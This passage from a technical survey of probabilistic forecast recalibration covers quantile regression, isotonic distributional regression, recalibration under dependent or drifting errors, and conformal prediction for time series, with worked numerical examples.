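Because the forecaster fits each quantile's line separately, two lines can cross. For example, suppose the estimated 90% quantile is 0.5 + 1.10x and the 95% quantile is 1.5 + 0.95x. At a forecast of 8%, the 90% quantile is 9.3% and the 95% quantile is 9.1%, which is impossible because the 95% quantile cannot be below the 90% quantile. The lines cross at a forecast of 6.7%. Crossing is most likely between neighbouring quantiles and for unusual forecasts, where few past cases determine the lines. The usual fix is to sort the estimates, so that the 90% quantile becomes 9.1% and the 95% quantile 9.3%.

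Gaglianone and Marins then turn the sorted quantiles into a density with a kernel. Some policy institutions, including the International Monetary Fund, instead fit a skewed t distribution to the quantiles. This gives a smooth density but brings back an assumption about its shape.

Quantile regression can also include other predictors, and each can affect the two tails differently. Adams, Adrian and colleagues, in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks*, found that the risks around consensus forecasts change over time, are asymmetric and are partly predictable. Tight financial conditions predict a greater risk of growth below the consensus and of unemployment above it. Pooling past errors over all periods would miss this. In forecasts of the Brazilian real, Gaglianone and Marins found that macroeconomic variables mattered for the risk that the currency would rise, while models based on surveys or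 financial data were best for the risk that it would fall.

Forecasters can also regress outcomes on several point forecasts at once. Gaglianone and Lima (2014), in *Constructing Optimal Density Forecasts from Point Forecast Combinations*, did this for US inflation, using forecasts whose models a user might not know. Electricity price forecasters use a similar approach. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) adds the requirement that a higher point forecast never lowers a quantile.

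These methods are most useful when nobody has issued a distribution, or when the errors are lopsided in a way that depends on the forecast or the economy. If forecasters already state informative distributions, regressing on their means alone discards the other information in those distributions. Kuleshov and Deshpande's neural network keeps more of it by using nine quantiles of the original forecast as inputs.

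### Isotonic distributional regression

A straight-line relationship is a strong assumption. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) assumes only that, for every y, the probability of an outcome at or below y never increases as the forecast rises.

The method sorts the n past cases by forecast. For each threshold y, it finds the values θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ … ≥ θ_n that minimise

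Σ (θ_i − 1{y_i ≤ y})²,

and θ_i is the estimated probability of an outcome at or below y for the i-th forecast. When all the forecasts differ, the solution has an explicit form:

F_j(y) = min over k ≤ j of [max over l ≥ j of S(k, l)],

where S(k, l) is the share of outcomes at or below y among cases k to l.

Suppose the forecasts 1, 2, 3 and 4 had outcomes 1, 3, 2 and 4. At the threshold 2, the indicators are 1, 0, 1 and 0. They should never increase, but they rise between the second and third cases, so the method replaces both values with their average, giving 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The formula gives the same value for the third case. Among ranges that include this case, the largest share is 2/3 for those that start at case 1, 1/2 for those that start at case 2, and 1 for those that start at case 3. The smallest of these is 1/2. At the other thresholds, the indicators are already in order.

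| Forecast | Outcome | Probability of 1 or lower | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Forecasts of 2 and 3 therefore share a distribution that gives the outcomes 2 and 3 a probability of 50% each. For a new forecast of 3.5, linear interpolation between the last two rows gives probabilities of 25% for 2, 25% for 3 and 50% for 4.

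Here the averaging in the isotonic step determines how many past cases each forecast draws on, so the forecaster has no bandwidth or number of bins to choose. In quantile recalibration, the isotonic step changes nothing.

The CRPS adds up squared errors like these over all thresholds, so minimising them at each threshold also minimises the CRPS on the archive. Henzi and colleagues proved that the same solution is optimal for the pinball loss at every quantile level, among all distributions that respect the ordering. The estimated quantiles cannot cross. On the archive, the probabilities are calibrated at every threshold. In the example, one of the two cases with a probability of 0.5 at threshold 2 had an outcome at or below 2. But a calibration guarantee for new cases requires a conformal band like that of Allen and colleagues.

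One weakness is that the forecasts of 1 and 4 each get a distribution based on a single case, which gives that case's outcome a probability of 100%. A forecast of 10 would get the same distribution as a forecast of 4, because the method doesn't extrapolate. EMOS and quantile regression extrapolate along straight lines, which may be better or worse depending on whether those lines hold outside the archive. Isotonic regression is also more flexible, so its estimates improve more slowly as data are added. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) proves that the estimation error in the CRPS shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts it to about a quarter. For a correctly specified normal model, it would fall to about an eighth.

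EasyUQ applies the method to single-valued forecasts. Walz and colleagues compared it with error counting on the temperature forecasts and on forecasts of daily rain at Frankfurt airport. They fitted the temperature distributions on data from 2010–2016 and tested them on 2017 and 2018 at 2,048 points around the world. For rain, they fitted on 2007–2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016. The table gives the CRPS in degrees and millimetres.

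| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days | Temperature, 5 days | Rain, 1 day | Rain, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES, single value | 0.998 | 1.543 | 1.125 | 1.686 |
| HRES with error counting | 0.731 | 1.123 | 0.850 | 1.100 |
| HRES with EasyUQ | 0.736 | 1.122 | 0.732 | 1.001 |
| Raw ensemble | 0.696 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.981 |

For temperature, error counting and EasyUQ scored almost the same, because the errors have a similar distribution whatever the forecast. Rain forecasts have much larger errors when they predict heavy rain, and EasyUQ beat error counting by 14% one day ahead, even after Walz and colleagues set error counting's negative amounts to zero. EasyUQ also beat the raw, uncorrected ensemble one and two days ahead. Much of that advantage comes from comparing an ensemble that forecasts averages over grid cells with measurements at a single station, and correcting the ensemble would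 remove much of this disadvantage.

EasyUQ's distributions are discrete, so they have no log score. Walz and colleagues also offer a kernel-smoothed version, but for rain, where exact zeros are common, the unsmoothed version had a better CRPS.

The ordering assumption fails when the spread changes a lot with the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 10 has a standard deviation of 1 and a forecast of 11 has a standard deviation of 2, with normal errors. The 5% quantile is 8.4 for the lower forecast and 7.7 for the higher one, so very low outcomes are more likely under the higher forecast. The two cumulative distributions cross at 9, where both equal 16%. If the second standard deviation were 1.1, they would cross at 0, ten standard deviations below the mean of each distribution, and the violation would have no practical effect. Walz and colleagues argue that most applications are closer to this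 milder case.

With an ensemble, the forecaster can order whole sets of forecasts instead of single numbers. Henzi and colleagues sort each ensemble's members and treat one ensemble as higher than another only if its lowest member, its second-lowest and so on are all at least as high. Two ensembles with different spreads may then be unordered, in which case the method doesn't require their distributions to be ordered either. On rain forecasts, this approach was competitive with three methods designed for rain, including a version of EMOS. But if too few ensembles are comparable, the method has few outcomes to average. In the extreme case where none are, it gives each past case a distribution concentrated on its own outcome, which fits the archive perfectly but provides no information about the next forecast.

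## What happens when the data are dependent over time?

A recalibration map does not depend on the order of the days in the archive, because shuffling them would leave the histogram of PIT values unchanged. But forecast errors often persist, so a forecaster who is too low today will probably be too low tomorrow.

### Calibrated on average but not ideal

Suppose the overconfident forecaster's errors persist. Each day's error keeps 0.8 of the previous one and adds an independent normal shock with standard deviation 1.2:

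e_t = 0.8 e_{t−1} + shock

Over many days the errors are still normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, because their variance is 0.64 × 4 + 1.44 = 4. The PIT values therefore have the same distribution as before, Q(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2), although they are no longer independent. With enough data, the forecaster learns the same map and gets the same corrected forecast, a normal distribution with mean m_t and standard deviation 2. The corrected forecast's PIT values are uniform, and its 90% interval, m_t ± 3.29, covers 90% of outcomes in the long run.

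For anyone who remembers yesterday's error, however, the corrected forecast is not ideal.

| Yesterday's error | True distribution of today's error | Coverage of the corrected 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean 0, standard deviation 1.2 | 99% |
| +3 | mean 2.4, standard deviation 1.2 | 77% |
| +5 | mean 4.0, standard deviation 1.2 | 28% |

The single map raises the average log score from −2.92 to −2.11, the same gain of 0.81 nats as with independent errors. Persistence makes a further gain of 0.51 nats possible, up to the ideal forecast's score of −1.60, but the map cannot achieve it.

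Conditional recalibration can reach them if the covariate is yesterday's PIT value, z′:

Q(u | z′) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(u) − 0.8 Φ⁻¹(z′)) / 1.2)

After an error of +3 degrees, this map moves the forecast up by 2.4 degrees and gives it a standard deviation of 1.2. The same remedy is needed when the size of errors persists, as in long stretches of volatile days.

### Forecasts that overlap

Even perfect forecasts have dependent PIT values when they are made more than one period ahead. Suppose an index changes by an independent standard normal shock every month, and the forecaster always issues the true distribution for its value eight months later. The error of the January forecast is the sum of the shocks from February to September, and the error of the February forecast is the sum from March to October. These errors share seven of their eight shocks, so their correlation is 7/8. The errors of forecasts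 issued four months apart have a correlation of 1/2, and those of forecasts issued eight or more months apart are independent.

Ideal forecasts for h periods ahead can have PIT values that depend on one another up to h − 1 periods apart, but no further. An ideal forecast is correct given everything known when it is issued, including every PIT value whose outcome has already occurred. Correlation between PIT values h or more periods apart is therefore a sign that the forecasts miss some available information.

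A forecaster cannot use the overlap to improve a forecast. In January, the outcomes of the seven earlier forecasts that share shocks with the January forecast have not yet occurred, so their errors are unknown. Ignoring those errors does not make the corrected forecast worse. The overlap does make the estimate of the map less precise, because 400 overlapping forecasts contain less evidence than 400 separate ones.

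### Independent PIT values and outside information

Independent, uniform PIT values guarantee ideal forecasts only when the forecaster uses nothing but past outcomes. Gneiting and Resin prove this, including for counts and other discrete outcomes, and call the restriction very limiting. Most weather and economic forecasters also use other information.

An example from Levi and colleagues shows how the proof fails without the restriction. Their forecaster issues a Cauchy distribution of random width for a standard normal outcome. The PIT values are uniform, and they are independent over time because each width is a fresh draw, so no check of uniformity or autocorrelation would find a fault. Yet the central 80% interval covers only 46% of outcomes when the width is 0.2, and practically all of them when the width is 2.

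The random draw serves as the outside information. Each PIT value is independent of all earlier ones, but it depends on that day's width, which cannot be determined from past outcomes.

Strähl and Ziegel handle this by splitting what a forecaster knows into past outcomes, which everyone can see, and private information. In its simplest form, their stricter requirement is that the PIT value be uniform given the past outcomes and the forecast. The forecast with random widths fails this requirement. Strähl and Ziegel extend it to several forecasters by requiring that one forecaster's PIT values be uniform whatever the others predict, which tests whether the others know something useful that the first does not.

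### Why the log score still improves

The 1999 and 2018 methods both assumed i.i.d. PIT values, so it was unclear how much harm correlation could do. Graziani and colleagues proved that recalibration improves the expected log score even without this assumption.

Let J stand for the information behind a forecast, such as the current state of the atmosphere. Given J, the PIT value has some density q_J, and the true density of the outcome is p(y) q_J(P(y)). The forecaster does not know q_J and multiplies p(y) by an estimate q̂(P(y)) from the whole archive instead. The correction changes the log score by log q̂(z), so its average gain over outcomes with the same J is

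∫ q_J(u) log q̂(u) du.

Now average over all the values that J takes in the long run. The estimate q̂ is the same for every J, so the averaging affects only q_J, and turns it into the pooled density q:

average gain = ∫ q(u) log q̂(u) du

This calculation does not depend on the order of the cases. Two archives with the same pooled density give the same average gain, whether the PIT values are independent or come in long runs.

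Because q is unknown, the last step takes the expectation over the probability distribution that a Bayesian fit gives for possible densities. The average of those densities is q̂, so the expectation replaces q with q̂ and gives ∫ q̂ log q̂ du, which is never negative and is zero only if q̂ is uniform. The corrected PIT values are also uniform on average over the same distribution, which is the second part of the theorem.

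The theorem has three conditions, and they carry most of the practical weight:

- **Stationarity.** J must keep the same long-run distribution, and the same J must always lead to the same distribution of outcomes. Graziani and colleagues set slow drifts aside, and suggest treating the time of year as part of J.
- **An expectation under the fitted model.** The improvement is what the fitted model expects, and a badly wrong model would still expect one.
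- **A good enough fit.** The real gain is negative if q̂ is too far from q.

Graziani and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to histograms, kernel estimates and isotonic regression, provided that the estimate is close to q. Even with unlimited data, recalibration does not make the forecast ideal, because q̂ averages over all states of the atmosphere and does not depend on the current one.

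### How much a dependent archive is worth

The third condition is harder to meet when PIT values are dependent, because neighbouring cases partly repeat one another. For the forecaster with persistent errors, the normal score of each PIT value, Φ⁻¹(z_t), is the error e_t, which follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.8.

The empirical estimate of Q(0.5) is the share of PIT values at or below 0.5. For two days that are k days apart, the correlation between being below 0.5 on one day and on the other is

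r_k = (2/π) arcsin(0.8^k).

This is 0.59 for neighbouring days, 0.21 for days five apart and 0.07 for days ten apart. For a long archive, the variance of the share is the variance under independence multiplied by

1 + 2(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + …) = 6.4.

So 400 forecasts count as about 63 independent ones. The standard error of the estimated Q(0.5) is 6.3 percentage points, whereas a formula that assumes independence would give 2.5.

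The factor depends on the level and on the pattern of dependence. At Q(0.05) it is 5.7, so the same 400 forecasts count as about 70 independent ones. For the perfect eight-month forecasts it is 5.9 at Q(0.5), so 400 of them count as about 67. Tests that assume independence will often reject such forecasts by mistake. For example, a test of whether half the PIT values lie below 0.5, designed to reject correct forecasts 5% of the time, would reject the eight-month forecasts about 42% of the time.

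Dependence also increases the amount of data needed before a small correction improves forecasts on average. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the forecaster states, a two-parameter map needs about 100 independent cases before it helps on average. If the errors persist with coefficient 0.8, it needs roughly 700.

### Fitting the density with a Gaussian process

Graziani and colleagues estimate q with a Gaussian process, in four steps:

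1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and count the PIT values in each.
2. Treat each count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for a number of independent random events, with a mean proportional to q in that bin.
3. Assume that the logarithm of q follows a Gaussian process, so that neighbouring bins tend to have similar heights.
4. Combine the counts with this assumption to get a smooth estimate of q and a measure of its uncertainty at every point.

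Using the logarithm keeps the density positive and lets the method treat the counts as normal without much error. In a comparison by Graziani and colleagues, the normal approximation was more accurate on the logarithmic scale with 3 values in a bin than on the ordinary scale with 14. No bin may be empty, and they recommend about five to ten values in each.

Suppose the average bin holds 8 values and one bin holds 16, giving it a raw height of 2. The logarithm of that height is 0.69, with a standard error of about 1/√16, or 0.25. If log heights have a standard deviation of 0.5 under the process, and one ignores the neighbouring bins, the estimated log height is 80% of the raw one and the height becomes about 1.8. The height of a bin with fewer values would shrink more towards 1.

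Unlike a histogram or an isotonic map, the fit also gives the advance estimate of the gain in log score, and the standard deviation of that estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The fit still assumes independence, because step 2 treats every PIT value as a separate event. When errors persist, PIT values arrive in clusters, and the model fits a cluster as if it were a bump in q. This can distort the estimate, especially with a small archive, and it makes the predicted gain unreliable.

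To reduce the dependence, Graziani and colleagues thin the archive, keeping only every second, fifth or tenth value depending on how quickly the autocorrelation of the PIT values fades. Users of Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation do the same with successive draws, which are also correlated. Thinning applies only to the data used for the fit, so the forecaster can still correct every later forecast.

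Thinning discards some information. With a coefficient of 0.8, taking every fifth of 400 PIT values leaves 80. These are still slightly correlated and are equivalent to about 49 independent values for estimating Q(0.5), compared with 63 for the full archive. An empirical map can use all 400 values if the forecaster widens its error band to allow for the dependence. Graziani and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian process over both the PIT value and time might make thinning unnecessary, but they leave this for later work.

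### A chaotic circuit and El Niño

Graziani and colleagues ran their first test on an electronic circuit with chaotic voltages, so tiny differences in the starting state soon grow large. The circuit imitates three equations for a parcel of fluid that rises and sinks. They predicted one voltage 0.8 milliseconds ahead from each of 2,048 starting states. For each state, they ran 127 forecasts from slightly different starting values, smoothed them into a distribution, and blended it with the voltage's long-run distribution. The resulting forecasts were too wide, which put a hump in the middle of the PIT histogram.

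Graziani and colleagues fitted the correction to between 200 and 1,600 cases and tested it on the rest. The average gain was about 0.6 bits per forecast, enough to multiply a bettor's wealth by about 1.5 per round. With 566 fitting cases, the corrected forecast usually scored slightly better than the original, but it occasionally scored up to about 2.3 bits worse, when the voltage landed in the tails that the correction had thinned. The gains broadly matched the predictions but were somewhat higher with the largest fitting sets, which they attribute to possible flaws in their choice of Gaussian process.

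The starting states were deliberately uncorrelated, so the circuit tested the estimator and not its behaviour under dependence.

The second test did involve dependent data. El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, which forecasters track by the monthly average sea surface temperature in a region along the equator. Graziani and colleagues took retrospective forecasts from five climate models, 50 simulations in all, for 430 months from 1982 to 2017. They used the first 36 months to correct each model's bias and to set the weights and widths of a mixture of normal distributions. This left 394 forecasts for each lead time from 1 to 11 months.

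The forecasts were still too high, and their PIT values were correlated even 15 months apart. The PIT values of ideal four-month-ahead forecasts would be uncorrelated more than three months apart, so overlap between the forecast periods cannot explain this, and the errors themselves persisted.

Keeping only every fifteenth month would have left about 26 values for fitting and testing together. Graziani and colleagues compromised by keeping every fifth month, which gave them 64 PIT values for the fit from the first 320 months and left the last 74 months for testing.

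| | Circuit | El Niño |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts available | 2,048 | 394 per lead time |
| Cases for fitting | 200 to 1,600 | 64, after thinning by 5 |
| Cases for testing | the remainder | 74 |
| Fault in the original forecasts | too wide | too high |
| Gain per forecast | about 0.6 bits | 0.2 to 0.6 bits |

The gains were clearest for forecasts at least four months ahead. The method itself predicted a less certain gain, only one to two standard deviations above zero for leads of two months or more.

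The 74 test cases and 11 lead times provide less evidence than they would if they were independent. The test months cover about six consecutive years, and correlation lasts over a year, so they amount to a handful of separate episodes. The 11 lead times share the same outcomes. Graziani and colleagues also fitted the bias correction once, on the first three years. Refitting it every month might have removed some of the bias without a recalibration map, so part of the gain may come from repairing an outdated correction. They note that the ocean warmed during the 27 years of fitting data, and suggest that a forecasting system's errors may change more slowly than the climate.

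### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, which dependent data violate. *Distributional conformal prediction* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) gives the guarantees that remain for a method that, like quantile recalibration, uses PIT values. In the simpler form of the method, the forecaster fits a model for the whole distribution on the first part of the data and computes the PIT values z_t on the second part. The score of each case is |z_t − ½|, its distance from the median on the PIT scale. Ranking these scores gives the prediction interval, as in other conformal methods.

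In the overconfident forecaster's five-day record, the largest score is 0.492, from the PIT value of 0.992. An 80% interval uses the score with rank 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, rounded up to 5, which is this largest score. The interval therefore contains outcomes with PIT values from 0.008 to 0.992, or m_t ± 2.4 degrees.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also propose a version that refits the model with each candidate outcome added to the data. They proved that its coverage is at least the stated level if the data are exchangeable and the fitting method ignores their order. They also proved that, for a time series, the coverage approaches the stated level as the data grow, provided that the fitted model converges to some fixed function, even a wrong one, and the empirical distribution of past scores converges to their true distribution. If the fixed function is the true distribution given the covariates, the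 coverage also approaches the stated level at each value of the covariates.

The conditions hold for β-mixing series. The coefficient β(τ) measures the dependence between the series up to some time and the series from τ periods later onward. It is 0 if the two parts are independent, and a series is β-mixing if β(τ) shrinks to 0 as τ grows. Many models of changing volatility, including GARCH, have this property.

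They tested the simpler form on daily US stock market returns from 1926 to 2021, with the volatility of the previous 22 days as the only predictor. Over five successive periods, they fitted and calibrated on half of the data and tested on the next tenth. Their intervals from quantile regression covered close to 90% of returns at all levels of volatility. Conformal intervals around a predicted mean had nearly the same width every day, and their coverage fell to about 50% when volatility was high. High volatility persists, so these misses would cluster in a crisis. The volatility predictor brings the recent past into the forecast, as yesterday's PIT value did for persistent errors.

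Another approach changes the ranking step. *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (2018), by the same researchers, compares the real series with versions that reorder whole blocks of consecutive periods. Neighbouring periods mostly stay together, so the rearranged series keep much of the original dependence. The result is exact for exchangeable data and approximate otherwise.

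Coverage at each value of the covariates is harder to prove for dependent data. With i.i.d. data, leaving one case out of the fit makes the fitted model independent of that case. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) explains that in a time series, the fitted model still depends on the omitted case through its neighbours. The paper extends the method to Markov processes, whose next value depends on the past only through the present state, and proves that the coverage of its intervals approaches the stated level as the sample size grows.

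### How much coverage dependence can cost

Ordinary split conformal prediction, which fits the model on one part of the data and ranks scores on another, often works well on time series without any modification. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) proved that it keeps approximate guarantees with finite samples if the series is stationary and β-mixing. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, sharpened the bound. If the n past scores and the next one form a stationary series, the coverage of an interval with stated level 1 − α is at least

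1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)].

Their proof compares the real series, which ends with the new case, with a rearranged series that ends with an older case. The rearrangement cuts the series in two and swaps the pieces. To make the pieces nearly independent, the proof first deletes τ scores between them. This moves any rank by at most τ, which accounts for the first term, and the dependence left across the gap accounts for the second.

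Suppose each error is the sum of the latest shock and the seven before it. Values more than seven periods apart are then independent, so β(7) = 0. With 400 past cases, the loss of coverage is at most 7/401, so a 90% interval covers at least 88.3%. The 2022 bound has √(τ/n) in place of τ/n, which would allow a loss of about 13 percentage points, before logarithmic factors. In simulations of such series, Barber and Pananjady found that the loss was proportional to the number of shared shocks divided by n, as their bound implies.

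For PIT values with a persistence of 0.8, the best τ is about 17, and the bound guarantees about 85% coverage from 400 cases. The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller, since the bound has to hold for every series with the same β(τ). But the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because Barber and Pananjady constructed series in which a 90% interval loses at least 22% of the coverage that the bound allows it to lose. They also bounded how far coverage can exceed the stated level, which shows that dependence doesn't make the intervals much too wide on average either.

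The bound gains extra terms if the forecaster fits the model on data just before the calibration period, because the earliest calibration scores then depend on the fit. It also does if the model uses the last L outcomes as inputs, because the scores then depend on one another more strongly. For forecasts several periods ahead, *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) shows that its own coverage bounds hold with the same constants at any fixed horizon if the series is stationary.

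### Coverage in a single run

All these bounds, like the guarantee for exchangeable data, are averages over possible archives. Dependence makes the result from a single archive much less predictable. If the PIT values were independent, the long-run coverage of a corrected 0.9 quantile from 400 cases would have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With the persistence of 0.8, the standard deviation is 3.3 percentage points.

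The share of outcomes at or below that quantile over a test period also varies by chance. Over the next 100 days, the combined standard deviation is about 3.4 percentage points if the PIT values are independent and 7.3 if they are persistent. Suppose only 80 of the 100 outcomes fall at or below the quantile. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate that this is three standard deviations below target and conclude that the map has failed. Under persistence, it is only 1.4 standard deviations below, which is unremarkable.

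*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) bounds the chance of such deviations for stationary β-mixing series. In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) derived the first central limit theorem for the coverage of split conformal prediction in a dependent series. The theorem gives an approximate normal distribution for the observed coverage, which an analyst can use to judge whether a shortfall is unusually large.

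They also dropped the mixing assumption, which can fail for simple series. Suppose each value is half the previous one plus either 0 or ½, depending on a coin toss. The correlation between two values halves with each extra period between them. But the binary digits of today's value are the past coin tosses, latest first, so today's value determines the whole past and β(τ) never shrinks. Zhai and colleagues instead measure dependence by how much a past shock still affects the present value, and that effect fades quickly in this series.

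In series with long memory, correlations fade so slowly that their sum has no limit. Dependence then inflates the variance by a factor that keeps growing as the archive gets longer, so no fixed ratio converts the number of dependent cases into an equivalent number of independent ones. Zhai and colleagues show that when this dependence is very strong, the observed coverage may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples. They estimate its distribution from many shorter blocks of the same series.

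## What happens when the forecaster's errors change over time?

The guarantees for dependent data require the PIT values to keep the same long-run distribution. If that distribution changes, a recalibration map learned from past data corrects errors that the forecaster no longer makes.

Suppose the overconfident forecaster keeps stating a standard deviation of 1, but the weather settles and the true standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5. The forecasts are now too wide, and the old map still doubles the stated standard deviation to 2, which is four times the true one.

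| True standard deviation | Log score, original | Log score, old map | Log score, true distribution | Coverage of corrected 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.92 | −2.11 | −2.11 | 90% |
| 1.5 | −2.04 | −1.89 | −1.82 | 97% |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.74 | −1.42 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −1.04 | −1.64 | −0.73 | over 99.99% |

If the true standard deviation is σ, the old map changes the average log score by 3σ²/8 − log 2. It therefore still improves the score when σ is above 1.36, even though it no longer fits exactly, and worsens it when σ is below 1.36. Adding new outcomes to the archive corrects the map slowly. If the archive holds 1,000 days from before the change, new cases make up only 9% of it 100 days later.

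### Learning from the same stage of earlier seasons

Some errors change in a repeating pattern. Rumack and colleagues describe influenza forecasters that predict too little change from week to week. Their PIT values are usually too high while an epidemic grows and too low after it peaks. The two errors partly cancel when past forecasts are pooled, so a single recalibration map would miss them.

Rumack and colleagues therefore fit a separate map for each week of the season. The map for week 6 is fitted to the PIT values from weeks 3 to 9 of the other eight seasons at all eleven locations, 616 in total. These carry much less information than 616 independent cases would, because neighbouring weeks and regions share the same epidemic.

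With so little evidence, the choice of estimator matters. The corrected density is a weighted average of the original forecast density and two recalibrated densities, one from a smoothed empirical map and one from a beta map. To choose the weights for one season, Rumack and colleagues correct the forecasts for each of the other eight with maps fitted to the remaining seven, then pick the weights that give the best log score on the outcomes.

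The three-week window was a reasonable choice for both fitted maps. In tests on the most accurate short-term forecaster, the window's width hardly affected the beta map, but the narrowest windows made the empirical map worse. A one-week window would give the empirical map only 88 PIT values.

The weighted average did better than either fitted map alone and produced the gains in log score described earlier. Unlike a single map, a map that varies by week can also improve the refinement part of the score, because it uses the week of the season as a covariate and can give different corrections to identical forecasts from different weeks.

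These maps used data from later seasons, which a forecaster working in real time would not have had. In the fourth season, the forecaster would have had 231 PIT values from the three earlier seasons, and in the first season none. The method also needs next season's errors to resemble those from the same weeks of past seasons, and a new pandemic strain might prevent that.

### Forgetting old errors

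When errors change without repeating, a forecaster can give recent cases more weight. A rolling window uses only the last n PIT values, as in the German electricity-price study with its 182-day archive. Exponential weights instead fade old values gradually:

Q̂_{t+1}(u) = ω Q̂_t(u) + (1 − ω) 1{z_t ≤ u}

With ω = 0.99, the weight on a PIT value halves every 69 days.

Harvey and Oryshchenko (2012), in *Kernel density estimation for time series data*, used weights of this kind to track the changing distribution of a series, and the same formula works for a series of PIT values. They caution that tracking works only if the distribution changes relatively slowly.

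A short memory adapts quickly but gives a noisy map. The table shows this for the forecaster when the true standard deviation of the outcomes falls from 2 to 0.5, which lowers Q(0.1) from 26.1% to 0.5%. The table assumes independent PIT values, and its last two columns give the average error that remains after the change.

| Memory | Standard error before the change (points) | Error after 30 days (points) | Error after 100 days (points) |
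|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window, 100 days | 4.4 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Exponential, ω = 0.98 | 4.4 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Rolling window, 1,000 days | 1.4 | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Exponential, ω = 0.998 | 1.4 | 24.1 | 20.9 |

Exponential weights with parameter ω give estimates as precise as those from a window of (1 + ω)/(1 − ω) days. These estimates respond to a change in the errors sooner than those from the window, but the old errors always have some influence on them.

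For gradual change, one can calculate the best window. If Q(u) moves by δ per day, a window of n days lags by about δn/2, and its sampling variance is V/n, where V = Q(u)(1 − Q(u)). The sum of the squared lag and the variance is lowest at

n = (2V/δ²)^(1/3).

If the same fall in Q(0.1) took 1,000 days instead of happening at once, the best window would be about 180 days. If it took 10,000 days, the window would be about 840 days. Some errors may change so slowly that discarding old data adds too much noise to be worthwhile, as seemed to be the case for the El Niño forecasts.

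In practice nobody knows δ, so forecasters choose the memory that would have worked best on past data. In *A Brief Survey on the Choice of Parameters*, Semeyutin and O'Neill (2019) used ten series of daily financial returns to compare the log score of each next-day forecast with a squared-error criterion, which for cumulative distributions is the CRPS. They favour the squared-error kind of criterion, although it takes more computation. Their exponentially weighted empirical distribution, which uses no kernel, was only marginally worse than the kernel-smoothed versions. The comparisons were in-sample, so they do not show how well the chosen memory would have worked on later data.

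### Adjusting the interval after every outcome

Rolling and weighted maps work only if the recent past resembles the near future. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method whose long-run coverage needs no assumption about the data. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the cut-off among past scores from a fixed target miss rate α, such as 10%. The adaptive method replaces α with a working rate α_t and updates it after each outcome:

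α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α_t slightly. With a target miss rate of 10%, one miss lowers α_t by as much as nine hits raise it.

Suppose the score is the forecast's absolute error, past errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and γ is 0.05. Then a period of unusually large errors begins.

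| Day | Working rate α_t | Interval | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | ±3.24 | −4.1 | miss |
| 2 | 0.060 | ±3.76 | 4.5 | miss |
| 3 | 0.015 | ±4.86 | −5.2 | miss |
| 4 | −0.030 | infinite | any | hit |

When the miss rate is negative, no past score is high enough to set the interval's bounds, so the interval must contain every possible outcome. Each hit then raises the rate by 0.005, and the intervals stay infinite for six days.

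The guarantee follows from this behaviour. Because an infinite interval cannot miss, α_t never falls below −γ, and by the same argument it never rises above 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T days gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses).

The left-hand side is bounded, so the number of misses can never stray far from αT:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19/T, so after 1,000 days the share of misses must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, whatever the outcomes were. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it is 181/T, which after 1,000 days allows a miss rate as high as 28%. They chose this smaller value because it kept α_t fairly stable while still letting it adapt.

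The adaptive method was tested on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a GARCH model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. A plot shows coverage over 500-day windows for four stocks on which a fixed rate had clearly failed. One was Fannie Mae, where the fixed-rate intervals missed the surge in volatility during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would for independent events that each had a 90% chance of occurring, and the method performed well on all 12.

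Coverage also depended on the score. Gibbs and Candès had divided each error by the predicted variance. When they used the undivided error instead, coverage moved much further from 90%, because the size of a typical error changed with the market.

### Can useless intervals meet the guarantee?

Long-run coverage is a weak requirement because useless intervals can satisfy it. For example, a procedure that issues an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth covers exactly 90% of any sequence. The adaptive method is not designed to do this, but the proof of its coverage relies on infinite intervals.

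Badly chosen scores can make infinite intervals common. Suppose the intervals come directly from the overconfident forecaster's quantiles, without an archive of scores. To cover 90% of outcomes, it would have to issue intervals with a stated miss rate of 0.1%. Even with γ = 0.005, a miss there lowers α_t from 0.001 to −0.0035, and the next seven intervals are infinite.

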